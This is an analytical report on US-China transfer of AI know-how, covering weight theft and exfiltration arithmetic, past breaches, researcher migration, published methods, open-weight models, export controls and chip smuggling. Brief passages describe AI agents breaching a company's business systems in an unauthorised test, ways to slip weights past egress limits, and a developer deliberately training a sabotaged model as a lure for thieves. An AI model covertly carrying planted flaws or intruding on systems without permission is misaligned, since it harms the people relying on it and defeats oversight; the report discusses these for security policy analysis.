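On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about the dangers of AI.

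Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since an outsider can't see most of a company's defences and could overestimate or underestimate them. But it matters less for state theft, because Anthropic had already conceded the main point.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections that Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic numbers its safety levels separately from RAND's, so its level 3 is not equivalent to RAND's. The August 2026 report stated that these protections should stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders were out of scope, as were states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop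 such attackers. It has a commercial reason to say that its competitors are no better, but little reason to understate its own security.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from several suppliers, some less secure than others. AI is helping attackers faster than it is helping defenders. And as Anthropic fights distillation by checking customers more carefully and hiding more of its models' reasoning, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison, so denying a rival one channel can increase the pressure on another.

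The companies have begun to guard against spies among their staff and visitors. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put up turnstiles and tented areas in its offices, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for internal risks, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI group. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing in November 2026 that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

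### Getting a terabyte out of the data centre

A thief who has got into the right computer still has to move the weights out of it, and their size helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a speed that many homes now have, the transfer takes a little over two hours. At ten megabits per second it takes about nine days, so a company that limits outgoing data to that speed gives its security staff much longer to notice the theft.

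A limit on how fast a data centre can send out data need not disrupt service to customers, because text uses little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, a data centre that generated 10 billion tokens of answers a day would send out 40 gigabytes, which requires less than 4 megabits per second on average. A busier data centre needs a higher limit, which makes it easier for a thief to hide stolen data in the traffic.

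The ten controls in Anthropic's report include limiting outgoing data, requiring two people to approve access to the weights, allowing only approved programs to run, and making privileged users log in again every hour. The report attaches caveats to six of the ten, but the public version doesn't disclose which ones.

A patient thief can get around a limit on transfer speed. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the size of the file, with some loss of quality. A leak of one megabit per second, which would be easier to miss, would move the full terabyte in 93 days, though nearly half of a seven-month lead would have passed by then. The limit also does not stop someone who copies the weights onto a portable drive and walks out. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, although the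 speaker expects this to become rarer.

Training secrets are far too small for this defence to protect. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, which would take five seconds to send even at the slower speed.

### What thieves have taken so far

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on the systems in Google's AI data centres, took roughly two thousand pages from the company. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied text from confidential files into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This avoided the checks that might have caught him copying the files themselves. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work on one model, and the network cards that connect them. While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese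 start-up and founded another.

The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that Google had not treated the documents as secrets, because thousands of its employees could open them. Under American law, economic espionage requires intent to benefit a foreign government, but not an order from one. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. The verdict does not show that the Chinese state directed him, and there is no public evidence that anyone built a working system from the documents.

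Early in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its employees, but it did not tell the public or the police because it thought the hacker was a private individual. The New York Times revealed the break-in more than a year later.

Weights have leaked too, though not those of the most advanced models. In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, a small American company, and its image-generating models were soon circulating online. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum.

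Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. A microphone would work well for learning about research plans but poorly for stealing weights.

The other incident was a security test that Anthropic had not agreed to. Researchers at the start-up Cathedral said their AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' details but no weights or source code, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.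 But RAND says internal messages are one of the places where training secrets are found.

A thief can also use a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. Because they had been able to query the model but not copy it, they could not keep using it after the key stopped working.

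As of early December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model, but this is only limited evidence that none has. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. An owner that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did after a breach in 2023. California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

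Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese companies do not have the latest American weights. Alibaba probably would not have run a distillation campaign as large as the one Anthropic alleges if it could have run Claude on its own servers. But an intelligence agency might hold stolen weights without sharing them with companies.

### Can a stolen model supply the missing know-how?

In the past, thieves often lacked the know-how to use what they had taken. East German industry, for example, never managed to mass-produce the one-megabit memory chip. Even with blueprints, engineers had to diagnose faults on the production line and work out what to try next themselves.

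A frontier model can do some of this work. It can write and correct programs, read technical documents in any major language, plan experiments and explain why one failed. It could also help adapt the software needed to run it on the thief's chips. A stolen model, unlike a stolen drawing, may therefore add to the thief's absorptive capacity. Anthropic's August report still rates the risk from models automating AI research as low, but with less confidence than before. Models now do so well on its best tests of this ability that the tests no longer measure much.

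Early in December 2026, the NSA warned that recent unpublished mathematical discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. A rival that stole a model capable of repeating such a discovery would not need to steal the discovery itself.

A state that stole a model's weights would in some ways be better off than a latecomer that hired foreign experts. The developer couldn't recall the model the way the Soviet Union recalled its experts from China in 1960. The state could also run thousands of copies at once without paying salaries, whereas some foreign experts were paid as much as a government minister.

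A stolen model gives less advantage to a thief that already has good models, because the advantage depends on how much better the stolen one is. Moonshot's engineers already have their own Kimi K3 to help them, so a model slightly better at programming would speed them up only slightly. The gain would be much greater for a state with no frontier model of its own, provided it had people who could use one. It would also be greater for China if an American company had an unreleased model far ahead of anything public. Withholding such a model from release prevents others from distilling it, but makes its weights more valuable to steal.

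A stolen model also lacks much of its developer's know-how. It learned from text and practice tasks, and its developer had no reason to include a full account of how it was made. It can suggest standard ways of training a large model, but probably not the particular choices that made this one good. It is even less likely to supply knowledge that nobody has written down. The makers of Fogbank did not know that an impurity made their process work, so no model could have learned this from their records. A model can propose furnace settings for making chips or turbine blades, but the factory still has to try them.

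Stolen weights stay as they were when copied unless the thief trains them further, whereas the workers whom Soviet instructors taught at Baotou later adopted new processes by themselves. Engineers who leave hard problems to the model may also learn less than they would by solving them, as seems to have happened when East German companies relied on stolen research.

A thief also risks sabotage. A developer could in principle train a copy of its model to make subtle mistakes in certain kinds of work and leave the weights for a thief to find, much as the CIA, by Weiss's account, passed flawed designs to the Soviet Union. Nobody can find such flaws by reading the weights, so a careful thief would have to test the model at length before trusting it with anything important.

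### The chips needed to run it

Running one copy of a stolen model doesn't take much hardware. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which came out in 2024, has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory. That is just enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, plus a little working space, and four-bit weights would fit easily. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which is trivial for a state and affordable for a criminal gang. The thief avoids the far larger cost of training a comparable model.

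The number of chips matters more if the thief wants the model to do research on a large scale. Suppose one server produces 2,000 tokens per second across all its tasks, and a task that would take an engineer a day uses 5 million tokens, including reasoning and failed attempts. The server would complete about 35 such tasks a day, and a thousand servers, with 8,000 chips in total, would complete about 35,000. These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the amount of work rises in proportion to the number of chips.

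China has much less computing capacity than the United States, but it has far more than 8,000 suitable chips. It could therefore put a stolen model to serious use, though not on the scale of the company that built it. Using the model for AI research would also require chips to test the ideas it produces, because most new ideas in AI have to be tested by training other models. Servers running copies of the stolen model would not be available for those tests.

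## Researchers who move and results that are published

A stolen model doesn't include what its developer's staff know but never wrote down. Without stealing anything, a rival can get some of that knowledge by hiring the staff, and can also learn a great deal from the papers and open-weight models that AI companies and universities release.

### Where top AI researchers work

The fullest count of leading researchers is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026). They define a top researcher as someone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2025 it accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors from first degree to current job, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). The career data come from profiles that researchers fill in themselves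 on the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share of these researchers working in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent.

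Those shares show where the researchers are, but not where they came from or which way they moved. Ma and Yang define origin as the country of a person's first degree. By that measure, 57 per cent of the 2025 group came from China and 13 per cent from the United States. Combining their percentages with the net flows they report gives approximate numbers of people.

| Researchers in the 2025 sample | China | United States |
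|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there | 5,900 | 1,370 |
| Of these, work there now | 4,070 | 1,220 |
| Of these, work elsewhere | 1,830 | 150 |
| Came from other countries | 100 | 2,300 |
| Total working there | 4,170 | 3,520 |

China is ahead in the bottom row because its universities educate so many researchers and 69 per cent of them now work at home, up from 57 per cent in 2022. It attracts almost no researchers educated elsewhere, whereas about two-thirds of the top researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad.

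This also explains a finding that appeared to contradict the September headlines. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported in October that China had introduced a visa for scientists and offered large grants, with little success. For every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, only one had gone the other way. The ratio, which was 46 to one in 2022, comes from the same Carnegie study. It compares people with a Chinese first degree who work in America to people with an American first degree who work in China, so IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) was wrong to describe it as a count of moves. Someone who studied in Beijing, took a doctorate in California and went home appears in neither number, because the study counts that person as having stayed in China. The study therefore can't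 measure returnees, who matter most as carriers of American know-how.

The American share could have fallen without researchers leaving. NeurIPS accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of researchers working in the United States probably grew. The 2022 figures also come from a much smaller sample than the 2025 figures. And a study of conference authors misses people who don't publish, who increasingly include those building the most capable American models. Among the researchers studied, Google was the largest employer in 2022, and Peking University is now. Some of that change may reflect what Google allows its staff to publish.

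### The people behind DeepSeek

A study of DeepSeek's staff offers more direct evidence about the people who build frontier models. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a database of research publications, to look up everyone credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 authors whose careers they could trace, 111, or 55.2 per cent, had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. An update they published through the Hoover Institution in June 2026 added two more papers and put the figure at 145 of 271, or 53.5 per cent. That fall of less than two points is too small to mean much.

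The proportion was lower among the most important contributors. Thirty-one people worked on all seven papers, and only ten of them had careers entirely in China.

The database seems to merge some of these people with others of the same name. The 2025 version lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the authors' current employers. It also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving between China and the United States several times, but published accounts of his life place his education and career in China. Such errors mostly give people foreign experience they never had, so the share who never left China may be higher than reported.

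Johnston and Zegart conclude for American policy that China can now train frontier researchers without American help, and their figures support this. They also conclude that American institutions train people who then leave. Their figures can't support that, because they began with people who had worked for a Chinese company, most of whom were naturally in China.

Measuring how many researchers leave America requires tracking people who are already there. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working in the country in 2019 and found that 87 were still there six years later. This group is small and unusually successful. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student in Texas gave a rougher estimate, based on personal acquaintances, that 70 per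 cent stay and 30 per cent return.

### What a researcher carries

A few returnees could still matter, depending on what they know. Papers mostly describe experiments that worked, but developers also run many that fail, and someone who saw those failures can keep a new employer from repeating them. This knowledge is most useful for large models, because many ideas that improve small models don't help large ones, and finding that out takes a lot of chips.

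Training practice is harder to write down. In 2022 Meta published the log its engineers kept while training a language model with 175 billion weights. Over two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the training by hand at least 35 times. At other times the training itself went wrong, and they returned to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Anyone can read the log, but an engineer who has been through several such runs is more likely to notice trouble early and to know which odd readings to ignore.

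Unpublished methods are the most valuable thing a researcher knows, and they go out of date the fastest. They are trade secrets, so a former employee cannot legally disclose them. But California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and a company has almost no way to check what a former employee remembers. A researcher who recommends one design over another may not know whether the recommendation comes from general skill or from a former employer's secret.

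Yang Zhilin is the best-known returnee. After a degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, he earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he worked with Google researchers on helping language models use much longer stretches of text. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in Beijing. Its first chatbot, Kimi, attracted users by reading very long documents, and its Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a lower cost, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* Yang had left America before ChatGPT existed, so he can't have brought home the methods behind it. His work on long texts was already published, but he also brought several years of practice with the problem, which other readers of his papers lacked.

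Yao Shunyu left much later. He earned a doctorate at Princeton, joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on agents that use a web browser. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent named him its chief AI scientist. He had therefore seen recent work inside a leading American laboratory, though there is no public evidence that he disclosed any secrets. If the computing needed for a given result keeps halving about every eight months, the methods he saw will be of little use to Tencent by 2028. His judgement about which problems to work on could stay useful for much longer.

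One person knows only a small part of how a frontier model is made, because hundreds of specialists divide the work. Like the foreign engineers Meiji Japan hired, Yao needed colleagues who could understand him, and Tencent already had many.

### Visas and travel permits

Both governments have tried to control this movement, the United States mainly at the entrance and China at the exit.

In 2020 President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In 2025 his second administration imposed a $100,000 payment on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Stan reports that the administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265. Chinese researchers already in the United States often avoid travelling abroad because they fear officials won't let them back in, according to The Star's *In the AI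 race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

China probably gains more than the United States from these rules. Suppose American officials turn away 100 people like those Sheehan and Zhuang followed. They prevent perhaps 13 from leaving later with American experience, and lose 87 who would have stayed. Even if only 70 would have stayed, this is a bad trade, because most of those refused will presumably do AI research elsewhere. American companies depend heavily on such people. According to an analysis by *The Economist*, cited by 凤凰网, 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. Ma wants the 2020 order withdrawn for this reason. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, said in a CNN report carried by KEYT that Chinese universities regard American visa and funding policy as "a gift from Trump".

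The restrictions are easier to justify for the few people who work on unpublished methods at leading companies, because even one of them could carry valuable knowledge. But a general visa fee falls as heavily on a student of machine translation as on a future OpenAI engineer.

The rules' effect so far is uncertain. Ma and Yang attribute the rise in the number of researchers staying in China partly to the rules and partly to the growth of China's own AI industry. But the Carnegie figures mostly reflect decisions people made years ago, so the effects of the latest changes should appear only in later counts.

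China's controls are more selective. Since early 2026, some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official permission to go abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that this requirement now covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, though it was not a general ban, according to a summary of the report in Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). New national rules that took effect the same month let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules or endanger China's "industrial or technological security". Analysts told AFP in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that this phrase is vague enough to cover a great deal.

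One cause was the sale of Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents. Meta bought the company for about $2 billion, and the Chinese government then ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to InternetUA's account of the Bloomberg report (2026). Chinese officials evidently think their companies now have know-how worth keeping in China.

The controls may keep it there for a while. They also make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn from colleagues abroad, and Bloomberg expected some ambitious people to leave early in their careers, before the rules apply to them. The controls help the United States by giving researchers already there a new reason not to go home, since they might be unable to leave again. The Thousand Talents Plan, by contrast, had attracted scientists partly by letting them keep a job abroad.

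Li, a scholar at a Singapore institute of international studies, suggests in CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) that famous researchers and founders will still find ways to cross borders under the two systems, while students and mid-career engineers will do so less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. But China restricts its most senior staff, so famous researchers and founders may be less free to move than Li suggests.

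### What Chinese laboratories learned from American papers

Visa restrictions don't stop published results from crossing borders. A paper costs nothing, unlike a licence. Its author, unlike a licensor, has no duty to help the reader, but a capable laboratory can often manage without help.

Nearly all language models, Chinese and American, use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Meta later published its Llama models with their weights and a description of their structure, and many Chinese developers started from them. DeepSeek's first large language model, released in late 2023, mostly followed Llama's design. So did Yi, a model from another Chinese company, 01.AI, which caused some embarrassment when users noticed that the company had renamed two parts of the design. 01.AI had still trained its own weights, which was the expensive step in building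 the model.

DeepSeek's later models improved on American ideas, including the mixture of experts, which Google had developed in a series of papers from 2017. This design divides parts of the network into many sections, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek used smaller experts and sent each token through more of them, which allows more varied combinations. Its V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, which saves a great deal of computing.

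Another was a method of reinforcement learning that OpenAI published in 2017, called PPO. When a model attempts a task, PPO compares its score with the score one would have expected, and a second network has to estimate the expected score. That network can be as large as the model itself. In 2024 DeepSeek published a version called GRPO that does without it. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the software compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

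advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The software then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. American researchers, including the makers of the open model Olmo 3, then adopted it.

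It isn't always clear whose work a paper is. The most cited paper of this century, by *Nature*'s count, describes a network called ResNet, in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

output = x + F(x)

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layer calculates from it. This design made it possible to train networks with far more layers than before, and transformers also use it. The researchers worked for Microsoft in Beijing. The lead author, He Kaiming, had studied at Tsinghua and now teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Microsoft has shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers since 2018, more than any other company, according to figures in The Star. Llama itself used a Shenzhen company's method for recording the order of words.

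### What American companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights, the sources of the training text and the amount taken from each. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all of these, along with the hardware, the amount of computing used and the training method, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. Google published the size of its PaLM model, 540 billion weights, in 2022, but did not publish the sizes of its later large Gemini models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategically important.

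Withholding the details has not always gained much time. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more time to think, but it did not explain its method. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1 and a description of its own method. DeepSeek may have had help from OpenAI's outputs, and it had been working on reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1 appeared. But OpenAI had also disclosed that the approach worked, which was important information.

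Secrecy probably delays weaker laboratories more than strong ones. A strong laboratory can often guess a missing detail or find it by experiment, but a university with few chips lacks the computing power for those experiments. The weaker laboratories include those at American universities, which used to learn from OpenAI and Google and now often learn from Chinese papers instead.

### American companies that build on Chinese models

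Chinese developers also publish many of their models' weights. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is free for anyone to download, use and modify, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes.

American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees in November 2026 named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Cursor's maker built its Composer 2 model by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on programming tasks, and said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into the Chinese original. Nvidia has trained its own models on answers from DeepSeek's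 R1. This is also distillation, but DeepSeek's licence expressly allows it.

These companies save the cost of pretraining a large model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have better models and gain little from Chinese weights, though they can use the published methods for making models cheaper to train and run. So the borrowing mostly helps American companies that are behind the leaders.

The committee chairs consider using the Chinese models a security risk. They warn that removing the models later would take years, and they want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A company that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send data to China, but it can't inspect the weights for hidden behaviour, and it depends on a supplier that may stop publishing.

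The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China also benefits, because free models let Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI cheaply, and their use of it generates real-world data that American developers would find hard to get. This may be right, but a factory that downloads a model can keep its records private, so developers get this data only if Chinese companies agree to share it.

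Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish. Foreign customers who hesitate to send their data to a server in China can run an open-weight model themselves, and a free model attracts programmers who might otherwise never try it. Those reasons may weaken if the developers catch up. Alibaba, which made its name abroad with open-weight models, did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest Qwen3 model.

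## Denying technology: export controls from CoCom to AI chips

A government cannot take back a published paper, but it can ban the sale of the machines needed to use it. Such a ban occasionally prevents a rival from ever getting the technology, but more often it causes a delay. For example, Russia refused to license the engine of the Su-27, and China's own engine became reliable about a decade after the airframe. A ban can also raise the price, because the rival has to pay smugglers or develop at home what it could have bought abroad. If the rival's budget is limited, it can then afford fewer machines, which also causes some delay.

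### CoCom and Soviet computers

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, started work in Paris in January 1950. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and, from 1952, Japan. They agreed on lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, covering weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial products with military uses. They never signed a treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. A member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for a major sale. In 1971, after long American resistance, Britain won approval for the computer company ICL to sell two large machines to a Soviet physics institute, with safeguards against military use.

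The Soviet Union still obtained goods on the control lists. Some sellers knowingly broke the rules, as Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway did when they supplied the milling equipment for quieter Soviet propellers. The National Academies' 1991 panel thought that diversion, in which a buyer in a third country imports the goods legally and sends them on, was probably more common. Many of these countries lacked the staff or the penalties to stop the trade, and some did not see the Soviet Union as much of a threat. In November 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized American VAX computers that a dealer was sending to the Soviet Union through South Africa.

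By Soviet estimates, about 70 per cent of the items the state's collectors obtained in the West in the late 1970s were subject to export controls, so CoCom clearly did not prevent the Soviet Union from getting samples. Smugglers could deliver a few VAXes, but the Soviet Union and its allies wanted tens of thousands of computers. They could not smuggle that many, or call the manufacturer when a smuggled one broke down. CoCom limited their supply of foreign computers and access to manufacturers' support much more than it limited their knowledge of how the computers worked.

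It is much harder to say how far CoCom's controls slowed Soviet computing. Soviet computers stayed years behind Western ones, but so did Soviet cars, even though Western companies had sold the Soviet Union whole car factories. Much of the lag in computers would therefore probably have existed without CoCom. The controls probably mattered most for chip-making equipment, because Soviet engineers could copy an American circuit but had trouble manufacturing it. In the late 1970s a West German dealer, Werner Bruchhausen, used front companies in California to send such equipment to the Soviet Union, which suggests that Soviet buyers wanted it badly enough to pay for the risk of smuggling it.

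Controls also weaken when countries outside the agreement learn to make the product. By 1990 the Soviet Union could legally buy personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, and CoCom removed most personal computers from its lists that year. The committee closed in 1994.

### Did controls stop the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, which makes nuclear weapons the most encouraging precedent for denying technology.

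Countries that export nuclear technology deserve some of the credit for how few states have acquired nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that had tested nuclear weapons promised not to share them, and the other signatories promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. India, which had not signed, tested a nuclear device in 1974. The exporters responded with a "trigger list" of equipment they would sell only under international inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American pressure led France to abandon sales of plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Since 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own.

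R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputes this explanation in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argues from the history of past programmes that small teams with modest resources built working gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for bombs, largely by themselves. A basic design needs only the materials and machine tools of the 1960s, which exporters can hardly keep from a determined state. If he is right, many countries that could have built the bomb did not, and their reasons for not wanting it matter more than export controls.

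A forecast made for Kennedy supports Kemp's conclusion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who co-leads Longview Philanthropy's nuclear programme. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden did not, although they had at least as much industry and science, so lack of access cannot explain why they stopped. Germany, Japan and Australia had American protection, and Robichaud argues more generally that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it.

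Supplier controls probably mattered more for weaker states. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but gave up its programme in 2003 without a working plant. Iran bought designs from the same network in 1987 and took almost twenty years to enrich uranium successfully. A country that can make a few centrifuges in a laboratory still needs thousands of reliable ones, and controls on parts make building them slower and more expensive. Pakistan shows the limits of blocking one channel. While France was being pressed to cancel its sale, Khan was already using centrifuge designs he had taken from his job in the Netherlands.

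### The American chip rules in December 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It still bans the best ones but has changed its policy on older chips several times. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Since January 2026 officials have considered applications case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in one quarter and then stopped shipping them in November. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

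Chinese companies could meanwhile rent better chips abroad, because the rules covered shipments and not remote use. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to end this. A summary by a law firm, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sets out the main requirements:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States.
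- They also need a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This includes foreign subsidiaries of those companies.
- Data centres that already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule measures computing in units of total processing performance (TPP):

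TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule applies above a total TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious attempt to train one in a single data centre. Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the threshold, because the rule adds together data centres that operate as one.

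The same rule removed model weights from the list of controlled technologies. The Biden administration had added some weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the measure. Keeping American weights from foreign rivals now depends mainly on the companies' security and on criminal law.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

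Court cases give some idea of how smugglers get chips to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes false labels, companies that looked legitimate and shipments through Southeast Asia. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 1,040 chips, about as powerful as 2,600 H100s. In a larger case, American authorities accuse the owner of a Californian company of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

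These cases include only smugglers who were caught, so they cannot show how many chips were smuggled in total. People outside the trade can estimate that number only roughly. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate.

Renting probably provides more computing power. A South China Morning Post report, relayed by the Russian site ServerNews, estimated that China can remotely use foreign computing equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out in October, before the new rule. One supplier, Megaspeed, rented out chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and investigators also suspect it of diverting chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration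 moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). On 23 November the United States added Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to its trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

### How far behind Chinese computing is

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, built in Inner Mongolia by Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the site probably contained. They concluded that it was running about 105,000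 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s.

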